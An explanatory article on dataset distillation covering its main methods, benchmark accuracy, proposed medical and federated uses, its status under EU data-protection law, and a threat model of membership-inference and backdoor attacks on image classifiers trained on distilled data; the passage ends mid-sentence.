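# Dataset distillation in private, federated, continual and unlearning settings, and its security risks

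## What is dataset distillation, and how does it work?

Dataset distillation, or dataset condensation, is a machine-learning technique that replaces a large training set with a much smaller synthetic one. A model trained on the small set should do nearly as well on new data as one trained on the large set. Almost all of the research concerns labelled photographs, and the small set may contain as few as one synthetic image per category.

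Wang, Torralba and colleagues introduced the technique in *Dataset Distillation* (2018) with an experiment on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. They computed ten synthetic images, one per digit. A standard network trained on only those ten images recognised 94% of unseen digits, compared with 99% for the same network trained on all 60,000.

Dataset distillation first attracted interest because it made training faster. In *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) used it to rank 720 candidate network designs. Training them all on the full data took about six days, while training them on 100 synthetic images took 19 minutes, plus about 50 minutes to make the images. The ranking of the best designs was much the same. A set that small is also easy to send and store. The distiller is the party that computes the set, and the recipient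 is the party that trains a model on it. In most papers, one research group does both.

Dataset distillation differs from several techniques with similar names or aims. Model distillation compresses a large model into a smaller one, but doesn't compress the data. A coreset is also a small training set, but it consists of real records selected from the original. Image generators can produce any number of synthetic pictures, which are meant to look real, whereas a distilled image only has to teach a network the right thing and need not look like anything recognisable.

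### The task

Call the real set $T$, the distilled set $S$, and the adjustable numbers inside a network its weights, $\theta$. A loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the network is on one example, and $L_T(\theta)$ is the average loss over $T$. Training lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the change in loss that a small nudge would cause, and moves the weights the other way. Let $\theta_T$ be the weights that result from training on $T$, and $\theta_S$ those from training on $S$. The distiller wants an $S$ far smaller than $T$ for which

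$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f_{\theta_S}(x), y)] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_{\theta_T}(x), y)],$$

where the average runs over fresh examples $x$ with labels $y$.

Nguyen, Chen and Lee (2020), in *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression*, distinguish two ways a model trained on distilled data can approximate one trained on the original data. In a weak approximation, the two models have nearly the same average loss, while in a strong one they give nearly the same answers. The paper uses the weak kind, as the field generally does. Two models that are each right on 60% of the images could both be right on as few as 20% of them, so equal accuracy is poor evidence that a distilled set has reproduced the original model.

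### The original two-level method

Ordinary training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Wang and colleagues adjusted the images. In the simplest version the network starts from weights $\theta_0$ and takes one training step on the synthetic set, with step size $\eta$:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \eta \nabla_\theta L_S(\theta_0).$$

The distiller then measures the loss of the new weights on the real data, $L_T(\theta_1)$. Since $\theta_1$ depends smoothly on the synthetic pixels, the distiller can compute how each pixel affects that loss and change the pixels to reduce it. An inner optimisation therefore trains a network on $S$, and an outer one edits $S$ based on that network's loss on the real data. With many inner steps, each edit is slow and takes a great deal of memory, because the distiller has to store the whole inner training run and differentiate back through it.

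The 94% accuracy on MNIST holds only for one set of starting weights, which the distiller knew in advance. The ten images used to reach it look like random noise. For networks with unknown random starting weights, Wang and colleagues needed 100 images to reach about 80%, and accuracy varied by about eight points between runs.

They could show why in a simple case. Take linear regression with $D$ input features, $M$ synthetic points in a matrix $\tilde{X}$ with targets $\tilde{y}$, and a single step:

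$$\theta_1 = \left(I - \tfrac{\eta}{M}\tilde{X}^\top\tilde{X}\right)\theta_0 + \tfrac{\eta}{M}\tilde{X}^\top\tilde{y}.$$

The result is correct for every $\theta_0$ only if the bracketed term is zero, which requires at least $D$ synthetic points, where $D$ is the number of features. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, so the bound would be 3,072 points. Deep networks can need fewer, in part because their starting weights come from a narrow distribution and they are trained for more than one step. Later methods draw fresh random networks throughout distillation to keep the images from fitting just one network.

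### Ways around the inner loop

Most later work tries to get rid of the expensive inner training run, or at least to shorten it.

Kernel inducing points, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, replace it with a formula. A kernel $K$ is a function that scores how similar two images are, and kernel ridge regression predicts the label of a new image from its similarity to the training images. Its training problem has an exact solution, so the distiller can write the loss on the real data directly:

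$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| y_T - K_{TS}\,(K_{SS} + \lambda I)^{-1} y_S \right\|^2.$$

Here $K_{TS}$ holds the similarities between real and synthetic images, $K_{SS}$ holds those among the synthetic images, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the solution stable. The kernel imitates a neural network with infinitely wide layers, and computing it is slow. *Dataset Distillation with Infinitely Wide Convolutional Networks* (Nguyen, Novak and colleagues, 2021) scaled the method up to kernels suited to images, but each run used hundreds of accelerator chips, and the published sets took thousands of GPU hours. Accuracy also falls when the synthetic images are used to train an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, ten synthetic images gave 64.7% accuracy with the kernel and 49.9% with a wide network of finite width.

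Gradient matching keeps the network and drops the long training run. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that if real and synthetic data push the weights in the same direction at every step, training on either should lead to about the same place. Their loss is

$$\min_S\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\sum_t D\big(\nabla_\theta L_S(\theta_t),\ \nabla_\theta L_T(\theta_t)\big).$$

The distance $D$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, summed over the units of the network, so it depends only on their directions. The distiller draws a random network, computes its gradients on a batch of real and a batch of synthetic images from one class, and adjusts the synthetic pixels to reduce $D$. After doing this for every class, it trains the network briefly on the synthetic set and repeats. On CIFAR-10, this ran twice as fast as the method of Wang and colleagues and used half the memory. It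 still takes a lot of computation, because the distiller must differentiate a gradient and alternate between updating the images and the weights.

A match at each single step can still drift over hundreds of steps. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, therefore compared longer stretches. They first trained many "expert" networks on the real data and saved the weights after every epoch, that is, every full pass through the data. A student network then starts from an expert's weights at some point $t$, takes $N$ steps on synthetic data, and should arrive where the expert was after $M$ steps on real data, with $M$ much larger than $N$:

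$$L = \frac{\left\|\hat\theta_{t+N} - \theta^*_{t+M}\right\|^2}{\left\|\theta^*_t - \theta^*_{t+M}\right\|^2}.$$

The score is 1 if the student stays at its starting weights and 0 if it reaches the expert's weights exactly. The distiller has to train the experts beforehand and then differentiate through all $N$ student steps. For CIFAR, training 200 experts took 8 GPU hours in total. Their saved weights took up 12 gigabytes, about 60 megabytes each, while the dataset's raw images take up about 150 megabytes.

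Distribution matching drops training altogether. Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, pass real and synthetic images of the same class through a network $\psi$ with random, untrained weights. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. They then bring the two average feature lists together:

$$\min_S\ \mathbb{E}_\psi\left\| \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\psi(x) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\psi(s)\right\|^2.$$

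Untrained networks are useful here because they roughly preserve which images are close to which. Zhao and Bilen also tried networks at various stages of training, and it made little difference. To produce 500 synthetic CIFAR-10 images, their method needed under 20 minutes to match the accuracy that an improved form of gradient matching reached in 15 hours on the same graphics card.

### A worked example

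The loss in distribution matching can be calculated by hand for a small example. Suppose a class has three real records, the numbers 2, 4 and 6, whose mean is 4. The two synthetic records start as 1 and 3, whose mean is 2. If the feature is the number itself, the loss is the squared difference between the means, $(4-2)^2 = 4$.

Each synthetic value has a weight of one half in the synthetic mean, so the slope of the loss for each one is $-2 \times (4-2) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = -2$. A step of size 0.5 against the slope raises both values by 1, to 2 and 4. Their mean is now 3, and the loss has fallen to 1. The next two steps add 0.5 and then 0.25 to each value, and the values converge to 3 and 5, where the loss is zero.

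The two values end as far apart as they began. The loss depends only on their mean, so each step moves both by the same amount, and nothing in the loss makes their spread match that of the real data. The result also depends on the starting values. Values that start at 2 and 6, or at −10 and 18, already have the right mean and never move. In the first case, the "synthetic" set would consist of two real records.

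Real distribution matching has less of this problem, because its features are complicated functions of the image and the distiller keeps changing the network. For example, if the square of each number is added as a second feature, the loss at 3 and 5 is no longer zero, because the real squares average 18.7 and the squares of 3 and 5 average 17. Minimizing the loss then moves the two values apart until they reach about 2.4 and 5.6. *M3D* (2023) applies this idea by matching higher moments of the features, such as their variance, along with the mean. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation*, a survey by Liu and Du (2025), lists several more methods that match covariances, quantiles or other measures of shape.

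Distribution matching and gradient matching are more similar than they look from their formulas. Zhao and Bilen showed that, in the last layer of a network, the average gradient for a class is a weighted average of features, with more weight on the images the network gets wrong. Distribution matching uses an average that gives every image the same weight.

### What else the distiller decides

Initialisation is the choice of starting synthetic images, before optimisation. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen allow random noise or real training images. Zhao and Bilen start from real images, as do Cazenavette and colleagues in their published algorithm. Real images start the optimiser close to a good answer, but they are also an obvious way for private records to leak. A larger distilled set leaves less to optimise. Zhao and Bilen note that when they start from many real images, the gap between the real and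 synthetic averages is already tiny.

Researchers usually give the size of a distilled set in images per class (IPC), most often 1, 10 or 50. The same IPC can mean very different compression rates on different datasets. Fifty images per class is 1% of CIFAR-10 but 10% of CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. Accuracy gains also shrink quickly as the distilled set grows. With trajectory matching on CIFAR-10, going from 1 to 10 images per class added 19 points of accuracy, and going from 10 to 50 added about 6.

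Labels can be hard, naming one class, or soft, giving a probability for every class, such as 70% cat, 20% fox and 10% dog. Soft labels usually come from a teacher, a network already trained on the whole real set. They carry a lot of information. In one variant of their method, Nguyen and colleagues left real CIFAR-10 images unchanged and computed only new labels. A network trained on 500 of these images reached 62% accuracy. In Zhao and Bilen's tests, 500 random real images with ordinary labels gave 43%, although with a somewhat different network and preprocessing.

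Soft labels can also take up more storage than the images. Suppose a method uses a new crop of each image in each of 300 epochs and stores a soft label for every crop. For 50,000 images and 1,000 classes, that makes 15 billion label values, about twice the number of pixel values in the images. *Soft Label Pruning and Quantization for Large-Scale Dataset Distillation* (2026) reduces this storage by discarding some labels and keeping the rest at lower precision.

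The distiller also has to choose a network to distil with, and the recipient may want to train a different one. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen reported good transfer between network designs, but they tested it on MNIST with one image per class, which is an easy test. Cazenavette and colleagues tested trajectory-matched images on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class. Accuracy was 64.3% on the small convolutional network that had produced the images, 50.3% on a VGG network, 46.4% on a ResNet and 34.2% on AlexNet. They describe this as not much over-fitting, which seems to understate a drop of 14 to 30 points. Distribution matching lost less accuracy in Zhao and Bilen's test with 50 images per class, dropping from 65.2% to 57.0% on a ResNet.

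### How accurate is it now?

Most methods have been compared on CIFAR-10. The figures below are historical, from papers published between 2018 and 2022. They show test accuracy in per cent, with hard labels except where a method learned its own. Wang and colleagues used a variant of AlexNet, and the other rows use small convolutional networks.

| Training data | 1 IPC | 10 IPC | 50 IPC |
|---|---|---|---|
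| Random real images | 14.4 | 26.0 | 43.4 |
| Two-level optimisation (Wang and colleagues) | – | 36.8 | – |
| Gradient matching (Zhao and colleagues) | 28.3 | 44.9 | 53.9 |
| Distribution matching (Zhao and Bilen) | 26.0 | 48.9 | 63.0 |
| Kernel inducing points (Nguyen and colleagues) | 38.3 | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Trajectory matching (Cazenavette and colleagues) | 46.3 | 65.3 | 71.6 |

All 50,000 real images give 84.8%. Distillation clearly beats a random sample here, and it still falls well short of the full data.

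By 2025 and 2026 the leading benchmark was ImageNet-1K, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most of the methods above require too much computation at that scale. SRe2L introduced an approach that later methods followed. It trains a teacher on the real data once, then adjusts each synthetic image until the teacher assigns it to the intended class and its feature statistics match those stored in the teacher. It then uses the teacher to generate soft labels. This is called "decoupled" distillation because the network no longer changes while the images are being adjusted. Other groups train a diffusion model, the kind of program behind most AI picture generators, on the full dataset and sample their images from it.

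Accuracy has risen fast. *Accelerating Large-Scale Dataset Distillation via Exploration–Exploitation Optimization* (Alahmadi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 50.0% on ImageNet-1K with 10 distilled images per class and 58.9% with 50, using ResNet-18, a mid-sized network. The earlier method SRe2L reached 21.3% and 46.8% at the same sizes. Training the same network on all the real data gives 69.8%. On the larger ImageNet-21K, which has over 10,000 classes, the paper's best result is 36.0%.

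Little of this seems to be due to the synthetic images. When Alahmadi and colleagues ran their method without the optimisation, which leaves real images with a teacher's soft labels, they got 48.1% and 58.4%. Optimising the pixels added only 1.9 and 0.5 points.

Mittal, Mehra and Kimball (2026), in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification*, tested this systematically. They trained networks on the output of seven recent distillation methods and on real subsets, under identical conditions. Their chosen subsets came from three selection methods, which rank images by how hard they are to classify or how typical they look and then sample across the range. These are their ResNet-18 results on ImageNet-1K, with the best method in each group:

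| Labels | IPC | Best distilled set | Random real images | Best chosen real subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10 | 15.6 | 9.3 | 18.9 |
| Hard | 50 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 43.5 |
| Soft, one teacher | 10 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 46.9 |
| Soft, one teacher | 50 | 60.4 | 60.6 | 61.0 |
| Soft, four teachers | 10 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| Soft, four teachers | 50 | 59.8 | 60.5 | 60.7 |

A chosen subset of real images does best in every row, though only narrowly with soft labels, and at 50 images per class even a random sample does about as well as the best distilled set. Choosing a subset is also faster. It took 2 to 6 hours whatever the subset's size, while the distillation methods that Mittal and colleagues timed took 7 to 52 hours for 50 images per class, not counting the time to train any generator they relied on.

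The CIFAR-10 results still stand, because Mittal and colleagues left out the older matching methods, which do not scale to ImageNet-1K. Distillation also won in one of their own tests, on ImageNette, an easy subset with ten classes. With hard labels and 10 images per class, the best distilled set reached 63.2% accuracy on one of the networks they tried, compared with 60.7% for the best real subset. At 50 images per class, the real subset did better. Distillation seems to help when there are few classes and very few images, while at larger scale most of the gain comes from the soft labels. However, someone who is not allowed to share real records cannot share a real subset instead.

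Dataset distillation is still usually tested on small image datasets. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026), on the robustness of distilled data, uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels) and ten-class subsets of ImageNet. Text gets far less attention. Liu and Du open their survey with the enormous data needs of large language models, but the newer applications they announce are video, audio, multi-modal learning, medical imaging and scientific computing. This is partly because all these methods adjust pixels by tiny amounts, and words can't be adjusted that way. The networks are also small. ResNet-18 has about 12 million weights, while large language models have billions, so claims about distilling the training data of such models would need separate evidence.

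### Terms from privacy, security and distributed learning

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a given record was in the real set. Success can itself do harm, because anyone who learns that a person's scan was in a cancer dataset also learns the diagnosis. Such attacks work because models tend to be more confident on records they trained on. The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, uses this tendency to test one record at a time. The attacker trains many models, some with the record and some without, and measures each model's confidence on it. This gives two bell curves, one for each group of models. The attacker then compares the target model's confidence with both curves, and a much better fit to the "with" curve is evidence of membership.

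Average accuracy is a bad way to score these attacks because it can hide an attack that identifies a few members reliably. Suppose an attack is tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and it labels eleven people as members, ten of them correctly. It classifies 50.5% of the 2,000 people correctly, which is barely better than random guessing, even though ten of its eleven positive labels are right. Researchers therefore report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, often 0.1%. This attack wrongly labels one non-member in 1,000, so at that rate it finds 1% of members, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

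Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on such leaks. A randomised procedure $A$ satisfies it with budget $\varepsilon$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in O] + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. With $\varepsilon = 1$, one person's record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. A membership attack with 0.1% false positives can then find at most about 0.27% of members. With $\varepsilon = 10$ the factor is over 22,000 and the formula promises almost nothing. The guarantee also covers anything that people later compute from the output without going back to the real data.

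The usual way to train a network under this limit is DP-SGD. At each step, it computes a separate gradient for every example and clips each one to a maximum length to limit the influence of any single record. It then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to that maximum, which lowers the network's accuracy. An accounting rule computes $\varepsilon$ from the amount of noise and the number of steps.

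A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, usually through its training data. The model works normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture, in which case it gives the label the attacker chose. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's label, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Both are high for a dangerous backdoor, so a recipient who checks only clean accuracy sees nothing wrong.

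In federated learning, several parties, called clients, train one model together without pooling their data. A server sends out the current model, each client trains it on its own records and returns the changed weights, and the server averages them and starts another round. Training gets harder when the clients' data are non-IID, meaning here that they are distributed differently from client to client. For example, one hospital may see mostly children and another mostly the elderly.

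Continual learning means learning tasks one after another. A network that trains only on the newest task tends to lose its ability to perform earlier ones, often abruptly, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is replay, which stores some examples of the old tasks and mixes them into the new training. Memory is limited, so what gets stored matters a good deal.

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular records from a model trained on them, for instance after a patient withdraws consent. Those records are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. Retraining from scratch on the retain set reliably removes this influence, but it is slow and expensive for a large model. Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead. Researchers judge them by how closely the result resembles the retrained model, both in its accuracy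 on the two sets and in whether a membership attack can still identify the forgotten records.

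## Why hand over distilled data, and whom must one trust?

An organisation that trains models on its own records doesn't need to share them. Distillation becomes more interesting when one party holds the records and another trains the model, or when the same party wants to reuse the records years later. In *A Survey on Dataset Distillation*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2023) sort the uses of distillation into three groups: work that requires many training runs, privacy protection (including federated learning), and the robustness of models. Work in the first group can stay inside one laboratory, but using distillation for privacy usually means that somebody trains on data they can't compare with the original.

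### Who gives distilled data to whom

An owner can pay a service to distil its data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, expect companies to offer this, for example to customers who already keep their images in rented cloud storage. The owner saves on storage and on every later training run, but the service sees all the records. The owner still has the real set and can use it to test whether a model trained on the distilled set is accurate. But the owner can't easily tell whether the service ran the algorithm it promised, because repeating the distillation would take the computing time the owner paid to avoid.

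An owner can also publish or sell a distilled set. Liu and colleagues imagine a buyer that doesn't want to pay for millions of images. The buyer also saves storage and training time, but it has never seen the real set, so it can't find out which people or cases were included, whether the labels were right, or whether the seller added anything. With a few real examples of its own, the buyer can measure accuracy but little else.

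Hospitals could exchange distilled sets instead of patient records. This would save some bandwidth, but the main reason to do it is that hospitals often aren't legally allowed to share the records. If a record in the distilled set looks odd, the receiving hospital can't look up the patient behind it, because the exchange is meant to prevent that.

In federated learning, clients could send the server a small synthetic set instead of model weights. The weights of a ResNet-18 take up over 40 megabytes, and a client normally sends them in every round. A hundred images of CIFAR size take up about 0.3 megabytes, at one byte per colour value. However, the server can't tell whether the images came from the client's records, and the client doesn't know what the server does with them.

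Finally, an organisation can keep a distilled set for its own use, to replay old tasks or to retrain a model after someone asks for their data to be deleted. This saves storage and may let the organisation delete the original data. Once the originals are deleted, nobody can check the distilled set against them or use them to make a better one.

These arrangements are mostly proposals. Neither the medical papers below nor the papers on attacks describe a hospital or company that uses distilled data in practice. Liu and colleagues only expect distillation services to appear. There may be unpublished uses.

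### Medical data

Medical data is the most common example because the files are large and hospitals must keep them strictly confidential. *Soft-Label Anonymous Gastric X-ray Image Distillation* (2021) gives both reasons for distilling stomach X-rays into one image per class. *Dataset Distillation for Medical Dataset Sharing* (Li, Ogawa and colleagues, 2022) makes the same case for chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients.

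Li, Togo and colleagues (2022) give the fullest account of the stomach X-rays in *Compressed Gastric Image Generation Based on Soft-Label Dataset Distillation*. They wanted to detect gastritis, an inflammation that raises the risk of stomach cancer. They had X-rays of 815 patients and used 200 of them for training. They cut each X-ray into overlapping patches and discarded unclear ones, which left about 136,000 in three classes: outside the stomach, healthy stomach, and stomach with gastritis. They then used the original two-level method to distill these into one, two or three synthetic patches with soft labels.

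Each model's score is the harmonic mean of its sensitivity (the share of gastritis patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A ResNet-18 trained on three synthetic patches scored 0.877, and one trained on a single synthetic patch scored 0.841. The same network trained on 9,000 real patches scored 0.823, but this comparison favours distillation because the synthetic patches draw on all 136,000 real ones. VGG16, a larger network, scored 0.923 when trained on two synthetic patches. When trained on all the real patches, it scored 0.917 from scratch and 0.955 from a pre-trained network.

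These impressive scores come with conditions. In the published algorithm, the distiller and the recipient start from the same random weights, which is the easy case in the original work on MNIST. For networks with batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the data inside the network, the recipient also needs those layers' saved parameters. Li, Togo and colleagues present the package as a way to compress a trained model, and it shrinks a VGG19 from 532 megabytes to 0.4. A hospital would therefore receive something closer to one particular model than to a dataset it could use freely. Li, Togo and colleagues also divided the patients only into a training and a test group and reported results for the best-performing synthetic images, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

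Li, Togo and colleagues conclude that the synthetic patches contain no private information because they don't resemble stomachs and so are "visually anonymized". But a network can learn to detect gastritis from these patches, so they contain information that a person can't see. Their appearance therefore doesn't show that they contain nothing private.

*Medical records condensation* (Wang, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) covers tables of measurements instead of images. Its best-known result is for predicting which patients will die in hospital, using PhysioNet-2012, a public collection of intensive-care stays with up to 42 variables recorded over 48 hours. Wang, Thakur and colleagues used distribution matching to distil 5,120 stays into 20 synthetic ones, then trained eleven different networks on the synthetic stays. The average score fell from 85.8 to 80.3.

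These figures are not accuracies. They are AUC values multiplied by 100. For this task, the AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 50. The other two datasets in the paper did worse:

| Dataset and task | Real training records | AUC, real data | AUC, smallest distilled set | AUC, largest distilled set |
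|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet-2012, death in hospital | 5,120 | 85.8 | 80.3 (20 records) | 80.4 (80 records) |
| MIMIC-III, death in hospital | 14,698 | 84.0 | 74.1 (400 records) | 75.6 (1,200 records) |
| Coswara, COVID-19 from breathing sounds | 987 | 73.7 | 63.2 (20 records) | 64.2 (80 records) |

Measured from 50, the score for guessing, the PhysioNet models lost about 15% of their advantage, and the Coswara models lost 40% or more. Larger distilled sets hardly helped. The main results also lack a comparison with a random sample of 20 or 80 real patients, which has proved important for photographs. On the positive side, the eight networks that played no part in the distillation did about as well as the three that did.

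The PhysioNet file shrank from 88 megabytes to 0.17. Part of this reduction is unrelated to distillation, since each synthetic record takes half the space of a real one with the same number of values, presumably because of a different number format. Because 88 megabytes is already easy to send, a hospital would want such a set for permission to share it rather than for its smaller size.

Wang, Thakur and colleagues claim that it would have this permission. They write that distillation "irreversibly conceals sensitive information at individual levels" and that researchers can share the result "without legal concerns". They support these claims with reasoning, plots and distance measurements, not with attacks.

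They point out that the networks used for the matching had random weights, which nobody kept, and they compare this to encryption. But the distilled records were optimised to match the real averages under any network drawn in the same way, so an attacker can draw new networks and obtain roughly the same averages. An attacker who only wants to know whether a certain patient was in the data doesn't need to reconstruct a record.

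The distilled records also look like noise. Age and height, which stay constant in a real record, fluctuate over the 48 hours. In MIMIC-III, most real stays are a distance of 0.4 to 0.9 from the nearest other stay, while the distilled ones are 1.3 to 1.4 from the nearest real one. This is decent evidence that the distilled records aren't copies of patients' records. It doesn't rule out membership inference, though, since a record can influence the distilled set without being copied into it.

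Wang, Thakur and colleagues accept that distillation reduces accuracy and that the distilled data is of little use for analyses that need individual records. However, they count it as an advantage that nobody has to balance security against usefulness. This is also a weakness, because plain distillation has no counterpart to the budget $\varepsilon$ in differential privacy.

### Fewer records, but no guarantee

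A more modest argument for distillation holds even if the data isn't anonymous. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires data minimisation, which means an organisation must limit the personal data it processes to what it needs for its purpose. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this principle in machine learning, gives the example of a hospital that hires a cloud provider to train a model. If the hospital distils its records first, perhaps only to save storage, it also sends the provider less data.

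How much distillation protects patients' data depends on where an intruder gets in. Staab and colleagues distinguish six points, and distillation helps most at two of them. An intruder who intercepts the training data on its way to the provider gets the distilled set instead of the records, and so does one who breaks into the hospital's archive, provided the hospital has deleted the originals. An intruder who steals only the finished model learns no more about the original records than the distilled set already reveals. Distillation does not protect against an intruder who reads the records while the hospital collects them. It also does not protect new patients' data at the remaining two points, because prediction requires their actual measurements.

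The number of records shared is also a poor measure of exposure. Staab and colleagues note that removing examples lowers the risk across a population but still leaves individuals exposed. Suppose a hospital with 5,120 patients shares 20 real records chosen at random. Only those 20 patients lose their privacy. If it shares 20 distilled records instead, perhaps nobody's record is readable, but all 5,120 patients may have influenced them. The influence is probably tiny for most patients but could be larger for one with very unusual measurements. Without a formal bound, the hospital can't say how large.

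Regulators accept synthetic data as a way to minimise personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, suggests in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that developers consider synthetic data before collecting personal data. It also suggests replacing some or all of the real data with synthetic data after collection, where feasible. Such measures can reduce the amount of personal data without making the rest anonymous.

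### Is a distilled set personal data?

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so it matters whether a distilled set counts as anonymous, which isn't settled. *Navigating the Grey Zone*, an April 2026 interview published by SYNTHIA, a European research project on synthetic health data, takes its title from the uncertain legal status of such data. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published in July 2026 and open for comment until 30 October 2026, gives some guidance.

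According to the draft, data is anonymous if the chance of picking out an individual is insignificant in practice. It gives three tests: no record is unique to one person, nobody can link the data to other data about the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about a person from it. Data that passes all three is anonymous, while data that fails any of them needs further analysis and may still be anonymous.

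Inference is the most likely problem for distilled data. The draft lists synthetic data and AI models among the sources someone might use to draw conclusions about a particular person, and membership inference as one way to do so.

The draft also weakens the argument that a distilled set is as harmless as an average. In one of its examples, a company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. Another report shows that five of the six engineers work in one team and earn €480,000 between them. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. A hospital that distils its records every month could create a similar problem, because the records behind consecutive sets would differ by only a few patients.

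The EDPB suggests testing whether an inference depends on someone's record by producing the data twice, once with the record and once without. If the inference works only on the first version, the data relates to that person. If it works on both, the inference comes from knowledge about people in general. A distiller could run this test, but would have to repeat the distillation for every patient checked. The idea is close to the definition of differential privacy.

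The EDPB's draft treats a dataset as anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, not just on average. An attack can count as successful if it identifies a single person, but the attacker must know which person. If a method correctly infers one employee's salary but the attacker can't tell whose it is, the EDPB doesn't count the attack as successful. This is a good legal reason to measure attacks by their true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

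The same distilled file can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another. A contractor that trains a model under a hospital's instructions acts on the hospital's behalf, so it has to judge the file from the hospital's point of view. The hospital has the original records and might be able to identify people that the contractor could not. A research institute that decides for itself what to do with the file judges it from its own point of view, so the file may be anonymous for the institute. But if the institute is likely to pass the file on to someone who can identify the patients, the file becomes personal data for the institute as well.

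A hospital that distils its records still has other duties. If a service distils the records for it, that service receives personal data and has the legal obligations of a processor. Anonymising is itself a use of personal data and needs a legal basis, with a further condition for health data. A contract that forbids the recipient to identify anyone can support technical protection, but the draft doesn't treat it as equivalent to a legal prohibition. The hospital also shouldn't call the data anonymous if people in it are still identifiable. Under these rules, relying on the arguments in the medical papers to publish a distilled set would be risky.

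### What each attacker can do

Some attackers want to learn about the people in the real set, and others want to corrupt models trained on the distilled set. The table lists six possible attackers, and the same party can be more than one of them. For instance, a distillation service that plants a backdoor has also seen every real record.

| Attacker | What it sees | What it controls | What it wants |
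|---|---|---|---|
| Curious recipient | The distilled set and the models it trains on it | Its own training and tests | To learn who was in the real set, or what their records contained |
| Malicious distillation service | The customer's real set | The distillation, but not the choice of real data | To plant a backdoor in the customer's models |
| Malicious data provider | Its own real set | The real data, the labels and the distillation | To plant a backdoor in the recipient's models |
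| Intermediary who alters a finished set | The distilled set, but not the real one | The images and labels that reach the recipient | To corrupt the recipient's models |
| Malicious client in federated learning | Its own records and whatever the server sends back | The distilled set it submits | To corrupt the shared model |
| Curious server in federated learning | Every client's distilled set | How it combines them and trains the model | To learn about the clients' records |

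Liu and colleagues study the malicious service. They assume that it controls only the distillation, so the customer may supply the data and the service has no influence on later training. In *SNEAKDOOR*, Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) study a provider that shares a distilled set because privacy or bandwidth limits rule out sharing the original. Their attacker doesn't need to know which network the recipient will train. The provider is harder to catch than the service because its recipient, unlike the service's customer, doesn't have the real set to compare with the distilled one.

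Of those who might want to plant a backdoor, the intermediary, such as a website that hosts the file or someone who breaks into that website, is the least able to do so. It has only a few images to work with and can't optimise them against the real data. Liu and colleagues tried something similar when they put an ordinary trigger into one of 100 distilled CIFAR-10 images, and the attack succeeded only 15% of the time. An intermediary could more easily ruin the model by swapping the labels, but a recipient with any real data to test on would notice the poor accuracy. A cryptographic signature from the distiller would reveal either change, but it would not help against a dishonest distiller, who would sign the corrupted set.

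A recipient could also look through the images, which doesn't take long if there are only 100. Liu and colleagues expect this and want their triggers to escape notice. But many distilled images look like noise even without a trigger, so a person has little idea what a clean one should look like. The medical papers rely on the same resemblance to noise when they argue that nobody can recognise a patient.

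## Was distillation ever shown to protect privacy?

Most arguments that distillation protects privacy have relied on how the images look. *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) made a more serious attempt, deriving a bound on how much one record can affect a model trained on distilled data and running membership attacks to test it. The paper won one of ten outstanding paper awards that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference (AIhub, *Congratulations to the #ICML2022 outstanding paper award winners*, 2022). Later in 2022, *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* (Carlini, Feldman and Nasr) criticised both the bound and the experiments. Most of its objections hold, though a few of its numbers need correcting.

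Dong and colleagues considered a shop or city that records people with cameras, distils the images and sends the result to a cloud server for training. They assume that the server's operator is curious about the real data and already knows roughly what it looks like. Data owners could already use generators that satisfy differential privacy, but models trained on the generators' output are inaccurate. Distillation seemed to offer privacy without that loss of accuracy, which explains the phrase "for free" in the paper's title.

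### Distribution matching with linear features

The analysis covers a simplified form of distribution matching, in which each feature is a randomly weighted sum of the pixels. Dong and colleagues assume that the real images don't vary in every possible direction and that the optimiser reaches the minimum of the loss. Averaged over the random weights, the slope of the loss is then the same for every synthetic image in a class, and each step moves the synthetic mean straight towards the real one. All the images move together until the two means coincide. An image that starts at $s_i$ ends at

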